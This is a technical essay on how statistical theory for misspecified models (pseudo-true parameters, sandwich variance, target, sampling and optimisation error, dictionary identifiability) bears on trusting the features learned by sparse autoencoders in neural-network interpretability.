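# What misspecified-model statistics implies about trusting dictionary-learning features

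## What does a sparse autoencoder assume about a network's activations?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal states, or activations. A standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rebuilds each internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called its dictionary. Researchers often read the dictionary's entries as the larger network's concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mentions entries from language models that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and to sycophantic phrases.

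Safety researchers use such dictionaries to see what a model represents without relying on what it writes. A monitor could then watch for a concept such as deception while the model runs. Researchers also hope to change a model's behaviour by editing the concept behind it, which works only to the extent that the dictionary's entries match the concepts the model uses.

Fitting an SAE means fitting a statistical model of a network's activations. That model is almost certainly misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. Estimation usually still converges to the setting that fits best, called the pseudo-true parameter. What we can learn about the network from this setting depends on which of the model's assumptions fail, and how.

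### Concepts as directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or one image patch. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes each concept as a direction in the space of these vectors, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the activation for the token "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A true feature is a variable that the network itself represents. Experimenters know the true features in synthetic data because they put them there, but in a real network true features are hypothetical.

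A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may need to represent far more concepts. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which causes little error when few features are active at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a small case. Two features, each either 0 or 1 and each active independently with probability $p$, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ as $f_1$ and the positive part of $-h$ as $f_2$ makes no mistake when at most one feature is active. With probability $p^2$, both are active and cancel, so the decoder misses both. The decoder recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which is about 95% at $p = 0.05$ and approaches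 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder recovers only half however rare the features are, so superposition in this case needs a nonlinear decoder as well as sparse features.

### The equations

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma\big(W(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, and $z$ the code, a vector with one entry per latent. A latent is one learned unit of the SAE, made up of a row of $W$ that determines when it fires and a column of the dictionary $D$ that it adds to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) traces the linear decoder to the linear representation hypothesis, and the use of more latents than dimensions to the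 superposition hypothesis.

Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$, averaged over many activations, while encouraging sparsity. The original method uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds an L1 penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ to the loss. This penalty falls when active latents become weaker as well as when fewer of them fire, so it also biases their sizes downwards.

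Later variants separate the two effects by acting on L0, the average number of latents active per activation. TopK keeps the $K$ largest encoder outputs for each activation and zeroes the rest. BatchTopK keeps the $bK$ largest across a batch of $b$ activations, so one activation can use more latents than another while the average stays at $K$. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, zeroes the rest, and penalises the number of active latents directly. With an L1 or JumpReLU penalty, the analyst controls L0 through the coefficient $\lambda$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that anyone training a sparse autoencoder has to pick a target L0.

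### The statistical model behind the loss

The objective predates its use on neural networks. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field fitted 192 basis functions to 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural scenes by minimising squared error plus a penalty on the size of each coefficient. The learned functions resembled the response patterns of cells in the visual cortex. According to a figure caption in the paper, the penalty can be interpreted as the negative logarithm of a prior distribution under which the coefficients are independent.

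For an SAE the corresponding model of the data, leaving the bias aside, is

$$x = Df + \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is a sparse vector of feature strengths and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ in every direction, and each $f_i$ independently follows a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to $e^{-|f_i|/s}$. By Bayes' rule, the negative log-probability of a code given the activation is, up to a constant,

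$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\lVert x - Df \rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{s}\sum_i |f_i|.$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ gives the squared error plus an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 2\sigma_\varepsilon^2/s$. The squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise and the L1 penalty to a Laplace prior, so the code that minimises the loss is the most probable one under these assumptions. With a ReLU encoder, only the positive half of the Laplace distribution applies.

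The Laplace prior is an odd description of sparse features because a draw from it is almost never exactly zero. Data generated from this model would have every feature at least slightly active in every activation. The exact zeros come from picking the single most probable code. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) derived the corresponding priors for the other variants, which do allow exact zeros.

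| SAE variant | Number of active latents | Which latents are active | Their strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | not modelled separately | not modelled separately | independent Laplace |
| TopK | exactly $K$ | every set of $K$ equally likely | uniform |
| BatchTopK | varies, with mean $K$ | every set of a given size equally likely | uniform |
| JumpReLU with L0 penalty | varies, with no fixed mean | every set of a given size equally likely | uniform |

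When a dictionary has more columns than the activation has dimensions, many codes can rebuild the same activation exactly. Lewicki and Sejnowski note in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding* that the prior selects among these codes. A model can therefore reconstruct activations well even when its prior is wrong.

Lewicki and Sejnowski learned the dictionary by maximising an approximation to the probability of the data, averaged over all possible codes. SAE training instead scores a dictionary by one code per activation, the one its encoder returns. Under that objective, doubling the dictionary's columns and halving the codes would leave the reconstruction unchanged and halve the L1 penalty, so trainers have to constrain the length of the columns. The SAE loss is therefore related to the model's likelihood but differs from it, and a correct model would not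 by itself guarantee that minimising the loss recovers the true features.

### Eight assumptions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) first assumes that features add linearly, so each feature contributes the same vector, up to scale, whatever else is active. Some evidence goes against this. Hindupur and colleagues cite concepts that differ in the magnitude of a vector and that no flat boundary can isolate. Shi and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the linear hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong form, in which all are, and report counterexamples to the strong form in some models. Probes and steering experiments on chosen concepts can support only the weak form. An SAE needs something closer to the strong form, because its loss covers the whole activation and its latents must account for the nonlinear part too.

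A concept may also add linearly but need more than one direction. Language models represent the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, which no single column of $D$ can span. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs trained on points of a circle learn latents that each fire on an arc. As *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) observes, an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the geometry somewhere in its codes. The SAE can therefore still be useful, but the mismatch undermines interpreting each latent as a whole concept.

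The dictionary must have enough latents, and nobody knows how many would be enough. Shi and colleagues list dictionaries with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the latter ever fire. The trainers chose these totals, which are not counts of features. Many latents probably overlap, according to the release notes for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. If the true features outnumber the latents, some latents may have to blend several of them.

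L0 has to match the number of features that are really active, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find in synthetic data that setting it too high or too low mixes features together. There may be no single right value. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, Lubana and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position in a text. The estimate rose steadily with position but stayed nearly flat when they shuffled the positions. They conclude that later tokens need more concepts, whereas every variant in the table uses the same distribution of active latents at all positions. The inference is plausible but indirect, because their estimate measures how widely activations at one position spread across many texts. This spread can also grow when later tokens draw on a larger set of features without more of them being active at once.

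An SAE's codes are non-negative, which can affect how many features an analyst counts. Suppose activations along some line are sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The line might carry two opposed features that never occur together, or one signed variable, such as how far a quantity lies above or below a reference point. The activations would be identical in the two cases. Olshausen and Field allowed coefficients of either sign and could have represented the signed variable with one basis function. An SAE needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, so an analyst who reads latents as features will count two features in either case.

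The Laplace prior and the uniform priors also leave out any tendency of features to occur together. Under TopK's prior, "country" is as likely to occur with "North America" as with any unrelated concept. The same priors treat neighbouring activations as independent, which direct evidence contradicts. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance of an activation. Geometry explains part of that share, since 500 vectors span a sizeable portion of a space with a few thousand dimensions. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) reports a tighter comparison on the image model DINOv2. A patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of patches picked at random from the same image, so position matters beyond shared content and the number of vectors used.

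The noise is supposed to have the same variance in every direction and no relation to the features. Whatever the other assumptions get wrong, such as the part of a curved concept that the features miss, ends up in the noise term and gives it structure. Squared error also weighs a direction by its variance, which may have little to do with its importance. In images, low frequencies dominate the error, so Olshausen and Field filtered their pictures to even out the variance before fitting. SAE trainers commonly rescale activations by a single number, which leaves the imbalance between directions unchanged. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, although disturbing that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations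 used two latents for the cluster.

Finally, an SAE assumes that its encoder can find the codes. With an overcomplete dictionary, the most probable code is a nonlinear function of the activation, and Lewicki and Sejnowski found it by solving a separate optimisation problem for each data point. An SAE replaces that search with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity. Its codes can be worse than those a search would find, even when the dictionary is perfect, and this shortfall is called the amortisation gap. Hindupur and colleagues show that the encoder's form also restricts what a latent can detect. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it cannot isolate a concept confined to a bounded region of the space. SAE developers reply that the network's own layers also consist of linear maps and simple nonlinearities, so the network might not be able to use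 a feature that only an iterative search could extract. Shi and colleagues note that this argument is untested.

### What trusting a feature can mean

Whether a failed assumption matters depends on what an analyst wants from a latent. Trusting a feature can mean three things, each with its own estimand (the quantity the analyst is trying to learn).

An analyst may mean that the latent corresponds to a variable the network uses. Supporting this more demanding claim requires intervening on the feature and showing that the network's behaviour changes through the route the explanation names. Reading a concept accurately from an activation is not enough. Shi and colleagues place readability near the bottom of a six-level scale of claims about features, well below causal use, and point out that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks.

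The claim may instead be that the feature would reappear in another training run with different random starting weights or a fresh sample of activations. Whether it does depends on the fitting procedure as much as on the network. Replication helps rule out features that appear by chance in one run, but if the loss is lowest at directions other than the true features, training can find the same wrong directions every time.

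Usefulness for a task depends least on the model being correct. *Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance, and defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept in the input. An analyst can test such a feature against labelled examples without knowing anything about the network's own variables. A latent that blends two of those variables can pass the test if the blend tracks the concept the analyst cares about.

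## What does an estimator converge to when its model is wrong?

An SAE whose assumptions fail still produces a dictionary, and with enough data that dictionary usually converges. Statisticians worked out what such an estimate converges to long before SAEs existed. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), Halbert White asked whether maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, still converges when no parameter value is right, and whether its limit means anything. He credited the convergence result to Peter Huber, who had proved a general version in 1967, and to independent Bayesian work from the same decade.

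### From the sample loss to the population loss

Let $\theta$ stand for all the parameters of a model, and let $\ell(\theta; x)$ be its loss on one observation $x$. With $n$ observations, an analyst computes the sample loss

$$L_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i)$$

and chooses the value $\hat\theta_n$ that minimises it. The population loss $L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; x)]$ is the same average taken over the whole data distribution. Its minimiser $\theta^*$ is the pseudo-true parameter.

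For any single $\theta$, the law of large numbers makes $L_n(\theta)$ approach $L(\theta)$ as $n$ grows. This is not quite enough, because the analyst searches over many values of $\theta$ and might pick one whose sample loss is low by luck. The proof therefore needs the two losses to be close at all parameter values at once. Suppose they differ by at most $\delta$ anywhere. Then

$$L(\hat\theta_n) \;\le\; L_n(\hat\theta_n) + \delta \;\le\; L_n(\theta^*) + \delta \;\le\; L(\theta^*) + 2\delta.$$

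The first and last steps use the bound on the difference, and the middle step holds because $\hat\theta_n$ has the lowest sample loss. So the estimate's population loss is within $2\delta$ of the minimum. If every parameter value outside a small neighbourhood of $\theta^*$ has a population loss more than $2\delta$ above the minimum, $\hat\theta_n$ must lie inside that neighbourhood. More data makes $\delta$ smaller, so the neighbourhood can shrink towards $\theta^*$.

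These steps don't require the model to be correct. We need that assumption only to conclude that $\theta^*$ is the true parameter.

### Closest in what sense?

In maximum likelihood, the loss on an observation is $-\log q_\theta(x)$, where $q_\theta$ is the probability density that the model assigns with parameters $\theta$. Write $p$ for the true density. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q_\theta$ is the average, over data from $p$, of the log-ratio of the two densities:

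$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q_\theta(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_p[-\log q_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_p[-\log p(x)].$$

The divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The last term does not involve $\theta$, so the parameter that minimises the population loss also minimises the divergence. In *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards* (2009), a review of White's later book on the subject, Cosma Shalizi describes this as a relaxed notion of consistency, in which the estimate converges to the best approximation to the truth instead of the truth itself.

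A conclusion drawn from a wrong model can still be correct, because the best approximation to a whole distribution can match one aspect of it exactly while getting another badly wrong. Harmon and Hoff (2018), in *A Pivot-Based Improvement to Sandwich-Based Confidence Intervals*, fit a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean, to counts that vary more than a Poisson allows. The maximum likelihood estimate is the sample average, so it converges to the true mean. If the counts have mean 4 and variance 12, the fitted model converges to a Poisson with mean 4 and variance 4, a third of the true variance, however much data we collect.

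### What the argument requires of an SAE

The argument covers any loss that averages over observations. *Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines its targets of estimation as minimisers of a population loss, with or without a penalty, and treats a probability model only as a way to devise a loss. SAE training fits this description, with the encoder, dictionary and biases as the parameters, so the pseudo-true parameter includes the population-optimal dictionary. Under BatchTopK, the latents that fire depend on the rest of the batch, so we have to count a whole batch as one observation.

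The Kullback-Leibler divergence interpretation does not carry over, because the SAE loss is not a likelihood. The population-optimal dictionary is closest to the data only in the sense that it achieves the best average tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity under the loss the trainer chose.

An SAE's sparsity penalty keeps its influence however much data arrives, because trainers hold its weight $\lambda$ fixed to get sparse codes at any sample size. Buja and colleagues note that statisticians usually think of a penalty's weight as shrinking towards zero as the data grow, which removes its influence in the limit. Consider a single feature of strength $f$ along a dictionary column of length 1, with no noise. Minimising $(f - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives a code of $z = f - \lambda/2$ when $f$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and zero otherwise. The shortfall of $\lambda/2$ is part of the pseudo-true parameter,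 so more data does not remove it.

Convergence to a single point also requires a unique minimiser, which an SAE never strictly has, because reordering its latents leaves the loss unchanged. This is harmless if we count reordered dictionaries as the same. A latent that never fires on the data is a bigger problem, since its column can point in any direction without affecting the loss. Quite different dictionaries may also have equal losses. The estimate then approaches the set of minimisers, and the theory doesn't determine which one a given run ends up near. In practice, near-ties cause the same problem, because the data cannot reliably separate two dictionaries whose population losses differ by less than the sampling noise in the loss.

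The theorem is about the minimiser of the sample loss, which training may not find. A formula gives the exact minimiser for a straight line fitted by least squares. But an SAE's loss has many local minima, and gradient descent may end in a poor one, or the training budget may run out before it reaches a good one.

The simplest version of the argument also assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, but activations from the same document depend on one another. According to Shalizi, White's book extends the theory to dependent data, so dependence need not prevent convergence. However, a million activations from a few long documents can carry much less information than a million from separate documents.

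Convergence also depends on the model staying the same size. If trainers enlarge the dictionary as they collect data, each size has its own pseudo-true parameter, and those parameters need not converge. Similarly, the estimated number of components in a mixture model can keep rising as data is added if the components have the wrong shape.

### Fitting a line to a curve

A small example makes the pseudo-true parameter easier to see. Suppose that $y = x^2$ exactly, with no noise, and that an analyst fits a straight line by least squares to inputs spread uniformly over an interval $[a, b]$. The limiting slope is $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Write $x = m + u$, where $m = (a+b)/2$ is the midpoint and $u$ is symmetric around zero. Then

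$$y = m^2 + 2mu + u^2.$$

By symmetry $u^2$ has no covariance with $u$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = 2m\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$ and the slope is $2m = a + b$.

| Inputs uniform on | Line that least squares converges to | Share of the variation in $y$ explained |
|---|---|---|
| $[0, 1]$ | $y = x - 1/6$ | 93.8% |
| $[1, 2]$ | $y = 3x - 13/6$ | 99.3% |
| $[-1, 1]$ | $y = 1/3$ | 0% |

All three rows use the same curve and differ only in where the inputs lie. The fit looks excellent in the first two rows. An analyst with data only from $[0, 1]$ could easily report that $y$ rises by 1 for each unit of $x$, then predict 1.83 at $x = 2$, where the true value is 4.

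Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) prove in *Models as Approximations I* that the limiting slope depends on the distribution of inputs if and only if the average response is a nonlinear function of the inputs. In Part II they generalize this into a definition, calling a quantity well specified if its value does not change with the input distribution when the relation between input and response stays fixed.

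The definition applies to a single quantity, not to a whole model. Suppose the average response is linear in $x$ but the noise grows with $x$. The usual linear model is wrong because it assumes constant noise. The slope is still well specified, but the average noise variance is not, because it depends on the distribution of the inputs.

*Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) describes how easily an analyst can misread such dependence. If income depends on education through the same curve for men and women, but the two groups have different distributions of education, straight lines fitted to each group will have different slopes. The analyst may conclude that education pays off differently for men and women, when only their education levels differ.

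The definition also suggests testing whether the estimate changes when some regions of the inputs get more weight. Buja and colleagues did this with the number of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient on the percentage of minority residents was negative when they centred the weights on tracts where that percentage was low, and positive when they centred them on tracts where it was high. The ordinary regression coefficient is a compromise between the two. An unchanged coefficient is weaker evidence that the model is right than a changed one is that it is wrong. In the example of the curve, inputs uniform on $[0, 1]$ and on $[0.25, 0.75]$ both give a slope of 1 because the intervals share a midpoint, so an analyst who compared only those two would see no sign of curvature.

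To apply the criterion to an SAE, which has no separate inputs and responses, we can treat the feature strengths $f$ in the equation $x = Df + \varepsilon$ as the inputs and the activation $x$ as the response. If the equation held and training recovered $D$, then changing how often features occur, or which of them occur together, would not change the dictionary. Researchers cannot set the feature strengths of a real network, but they can train SAEs on different text. A direction that shifts with the text would fail the criterion, provided that both bodies of text contain the same features. If one of them lacks a feature, an SAE trained on it cannot learn that feature, and the dictionaries would differ even under a correct model.

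### Error bars around the pseudo-true parameter

With finite data the estimate misses $\theta^*$ by a random amount, and White's theory gives the size of the miss. Harmon and Hoff set out the derivation for one parameter. At the sample minimum the average gradient of the loss is zero. If we expand that gradient around $\theta^*$, we get

$$0 \approx \bar g + A(\hat\theta_n - \theta^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat\theta_n - \theta^* \approx -A^{-1}\bar g,$$

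where $\bar g$ is the average gradient at $\theta^*$ over the sample and $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss. The gradient at $\theta^*$ has mean zero. Let $B$ be its covariance across single observations. By the central limit theorem, $\bar g$ is approximately normal with covariance $B/n$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_n) \approx \frac{A^{-1} B A^{-1}}{n}.$$

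Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because $A^{-1}$ appears on both sides. The estimate varies less when the loss curves sharply around its minimum, and more when the gradient differs a lot between observations.

In maximum likelihood with a correct model, $A$ and $B$ are equal, and the sandwich formula reduces to the textbook variance $A^{-1}/n$. With a wrong model, $A$ and $B$ generally differ. For the Poisson fitted to counts with mean 4 and variance 12, the textbook formula gives $4/n$, while the sandwich formula gives $12/n$, the true variance of a sample average. The textbook standard error is therefore too small by a factor of about 1.7, even though the estimate converges to the true mean.

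A wrong model can create sampling error even without noise. When $y = x^2$ exactly, lines fitted to two samples of inputs from $[0, 1]$ still differ slightly, because one sample may contain more points from the steep part of the curve. The sandwich formula gives a slope variance of $11/(105n)$. The textbook formula gives $1/(15n)$, so its standard error is about 20% too small. Each formula gives the same variance for inputs from $[1, 2]$ as for inputs from $[0, 1]$.

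The error can go in either direction. In the Los Angeles data, Buja and colleagues found that the sandwich estimator raised the standard error for the percentage of industrial buildings from 0.32 to 0.59, which made an apparently significant coefficient unconvincing. For median income, it lowered the standard error from 0.19 to 0.11.

Harmon and Hoff report that in small samples, sandwich intervals often contain the pseudo-true parameter less frequently than they should, because the analyst has to estimate $A$ and $B$ as well. For an SAE, these matrices are too large to compute. An SAE with 16,384 latents on activations of 2,304 dimensions has about 75 million weights, so $A$ would have more than five thousand trillion entries. The practical substitute is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement, refits the model on each one and measures how much the estimates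 vary. Buja and colleagues show that in regression it estimates the same variance as the sandwich. For an SAE, the spread would also include differences in how well each training run succeeded.

### Is the best approximation worth estimating?

The statistician David Freedman questioned the value of sandwich standard errors in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009). He argued that if a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, so the sandwich adds little. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance, but the parameters are "likely to be meaningless", except perhaps as descriptive statistics. He doubted that applied workers should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter", in a passage that Buja and colleagues quote.

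With 1,000 observations from the curve, the 95% interval for the fitted line's slope is about $1 \pm 0.02$ on $[0, 1]$ and $3 \pm 0.02$ on $[1, 2]$. Each interval is accurate for the slope of the best-fitting line on its own range. An analyst who took either one for the slope of the whole relation between $x$ and $y$ would be confident and wrong, and collecting more data would only make the analyst more confident.

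The first half of Freedman's argument is less secure. On $[1, 2]$ the line explains over 99% of the variation in $y$, so by a common measure the model is nearly correct, yet the textbook standard error is still 20% too small. It would be about right if the data also had random noise of constant variance that was much larger than the curvature. The accuracy of the standard error therefore depends on how much of the remaining error is curvature and how much is noise, which the overall fit may not show.

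His critics answer the second half by saying that a best approximation can be worth knowing in its own right. Berk and colleagues point out that the alternative, revising a model until it passes every test, uses the data to choose the model, which invalidates the usual inferences from the same data. Sometimes the variables that a correct model needs are also unavailable. Buja and colleagues accept that a parameter defined by best approximation needs a useful interpretation, and they supply one for slopes. Whatever the true relation looks like, the least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the lines joining every pair of data points, with weights proportional to the squared horizontal distance between the points. For $y = x^2$, the line joining the points at $x$ and $x'$ has slope $x + x'$, so the average depends on where the points lie.

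This reply works for regression because the interpretation does not use the assumption that failed. But the answer may still be uninformative. On $[-1, 1]$ the average slope is zero, which is correct but hides the fact that the curve falls and then rises. Buja and colleagues acknowledge that there is no overall direction of association in that case.

We can likewise describe an SAE's whole population-optimal dictionary as the best sparse summary of a network's activations on certain text, for a given number of latents and level of sparsity. That may be enough for compressing activations or looking for candidate concepts. A single column is harder to interpret. In regression, a variable's coefficient depends on which other variables are in the equation, and it can even change sign when one of them is removed. Buja and colleagues therefore treat the coefficients from two different equations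 as different quantities, and they think giving them the same symbol causes confusion. By the same reasoning, two similar-looking latents from dictionaries of different sizes estimate different quantities, because the training loss defines each column jointly with all the others. Calling both of them "the deception feature" would assume a common target, which the theory of misspecified models does not provide.

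### Three sources of error

Let $\theta_0$ be the quantity an analyst wants, such as the dictionary of true features in synthetic data, and let $\tilde\theta$ be what training returns. The total error splits into three parts:

$$\tilde\theta - \theta_0 = \underbrace{(\theta^* - \theta_0)}_{\text{target error}} + \underbrace{(\hat\theta_n - \theta^*)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(\tilde\theta - \hat\theta_n)}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

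Target error is the distance from the truth to the population optimum. Sampling error comes from having a finite sample, and optimisation error from failing to reach the minimum of the sample loss. Subtracting one dictionary from another makes sense only after we have matched their columns. If a concept is curved and no column could represent it, there is no $\theta_0$ of the right form, and the analyst has to choose another way to measure the distance from the truth to the optimum.

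The parts behave differently in the line example. Suppose the analyst wants the slope of the curve at $x = 1$, which is 2, and has inputs from $[0, 1]$. Instead of using the exact formula, the analyst starts from a slope of zero and takes 24 steps of gradient descent, each of which closes a twelfth of the remaining gap to the formula's slope. About 12% of the initial gap is then left.

| Observations | Target error | Typical sampling error | Optimisation error |
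|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1 | 0.03 | about −0.12 |
| 10,000 | −1 | 0.003 | about −0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | −1 | 0.0003 | about −0.12 |

If the conditions for convergence hold, sampling error is the only error certain to shrink as data accumulate. Optimisation error falls with further steps in this example because the loss has a single minimum, but an SAE run that has settled in a poor local minimum may stay there. Sampling error and optimisation error are also easy to confuse in SAE training, because trainers often use fresh activations at every step. A longer run then adds both data and optimisation steps, and either could explain an improvement.

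Target error depends on the choices that define the loss, including the number of latents, the sparsity level, the form of the encoder and the mix of text. Changing any of them can move the optimum towards the truth or away from it. In the example, drawing inputs from $[1, 2]$ instead of $[0, 1]$ changes the target error to $+1$.

Repeating the training can reveal only some sources of error. Two runs on the same activations with different random starting weights can differ because of optimisation error or because the loss has tied minima. Two runs on separate samples of the same kind of text can also differ because of sampling error. Neither comparison reveals target error, since all the runs share it. Measuring it directly requires data whose true features the experimenter already knows.

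The loss cannot reveal this either. By definition, $\theta^*$ minimises the population loss, so if the true dictionary is not also a minimiser, it has a higher loss than the population-optimal one. In that case, a perfect optimiser with unlimited data would move an SAE initialised at the true dictionary away from it.

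## Would the true features be recovered if the assumptions were right?

The population-optimal dictionary can differ from the true one because the model is wrong. But recovery can also fail when the model is right, meaning that every activation is a sum $x = Df$ with at most $k$ of $m$ true features active and little noise. For an SAE to recover the features, the data must fit only one dictionary, and training must find it. Theorists have proved that the first requirement is met under fairly broad conditions. Training often fails to meet the second, even on synthetic data built to fit the model.

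### When the data allow only one dictionary

Suppose each activation contains exactly two features. Activations that contain features 1 and 2 spread over the plane spanned by their directions $d_1$ and $d_2$. We can't identify either direction from this plane alone, because any two distinct directions in it can reconstruct all its points. But activations that contain features 1 and 3 spread over a second plane, which meets the first along the line through $d_1$. We can therefore recover the directions of features that occur in varied combinations, but only the plane of two features that always occur together.

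Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) proved a theorem based on this idea in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*. They require that no two different codes with at most $k$ active entries produce the same activation. For each feature, the combinations that contain it must have no other feature in common, and each combination must occur often enough and with varied strengths. Under these conditions, if a dictionary with $m$ columns rebuilds every activation to within a small error $\varepsilon$, using at most $k$ columns each time, then its columns match the true ones to within a constant times $\varepsilon$, up to order and scale.

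The error has to be small for the true features to be recovered. If two perpendicular features of strength 1 occur one at a time, and we accept errors of up to 0.71, a single dictionary column halfway between them can represent both.

The condition on codes is mild, because almost every dictionary meets it when the activations have at least $2k$ dimensions. The sample size is much more demanding, because the proof uses $m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$ activations for $m$ features with $k$ active. That is 96 activations for six features with two active, but more than $10^{101}$ for 4,096 features with 40 active. This many activations are sufficient but not necessary, and far fewer may be enough.

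SAE trainers also don't know $m$. If the dictionary has more columns than there are features, the theorem guarantees only that some of the true features appear in it. Each extra column lowers the guaranteed number by at least one, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a dictionary of twice the true size. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness result that doesn't require knowing the number of features in advance, as long as each activation contains few of them and their directions are nearly perpendicular. The result identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data.

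### How distinct the directions must be

Two codes with at most $k$ active entries differ in at most $2k$ entries. They can produce the same activation only if some combination of up to $2k$ columns cancels to zero. When there is noise, a near-cancellation is almost as bad. The restricted isometry property excludes both by requiring, for some $\delta$ below 1,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

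for every $z$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. The dictionary then roughly preserves the distance between any two sparse codes.

Random directions have this property with high probability once the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $k\ln(m/k)$. For a million features with 100 active, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this requires about 920 dimensions, while recovery by a linear map requires about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the property to hold but not for linear recovery. Both requirements are rough estimates because the unknown constants were set to one.

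Nobody can check restricted isometry directly for a trained dictionary, because there are too many combinations of columns. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns, is easy to compute and gives a stricter test. Cumulative coherence is the largest total overlap, over all columns, between a column and the $k$ others closest to it. Low cumulative coherence implies restricted isometry, but a dictionary can have restricted isometry without it.

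### A minimum near the truth

Uniqueness theorems describe the dictionaries that fit the data, but they don't give a method for finding one. SAE training follows the gradient of a loss, so we also need to know where the minima of that loss are.

Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (*Sparse and spurious*, 2014) studied the squared error plus an L1 penalty, with each activation given its best possible code. They proved that, with high probability, this loss has a local minimum close to the true dictionary, even with noise and a limited amount of unrelated data. The number of activations needed grows like $d\,m^3$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. They did not show whether other minima are lower or whether training would reach this one.

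A penalty of fixed weight can keep the minimum away from the truth even with unlimited data. Consider two features with perpendicular directions, each independently active with probability $p$ and always with strength 1. Tilt both columns of the dictionary towards each other by a small angle $\theta$. When one feature is active, its column now misses it slightly, and the loss rises by about $\theta^2$. When both are active, their sum lies between the columns, so smaller codes can rebuild it and the loss falls by about $2\lambda\theta$. For a small $\lambda$, the average change is roughly

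$$2p(1-p)\,\theta^2 - 2p^2\lambda\,\theta,$$

which is lowest at $\theta = \lambda p / (2(1-p))$. With $p = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the best columns lean towards each other by about 0.6 degrees each. The bias is small here and shrinks as features become rarer, but the true dictionary is not a minimum of the loss.

Maximum likelihood under a correct model would not have this problem, because the true dictionary is one of its population optima. SAEs lack that guarantee because their loss scores a dictionary on a single code per activation. This shortcut comes from sparse coding, and the loss that Gribonval and colleagues analyse also uses it.

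Their theorem avoids the tilt by assuming that strengths can be positive or negative and that the strengths of features active together are uncorrelated. Pairs with opposite signs then raise the loss by as much as pairs with equal signs lower it, so the first-order effect cancels. The theorem does not apply to an SAE with non-negative features, which violates the sign assumption.

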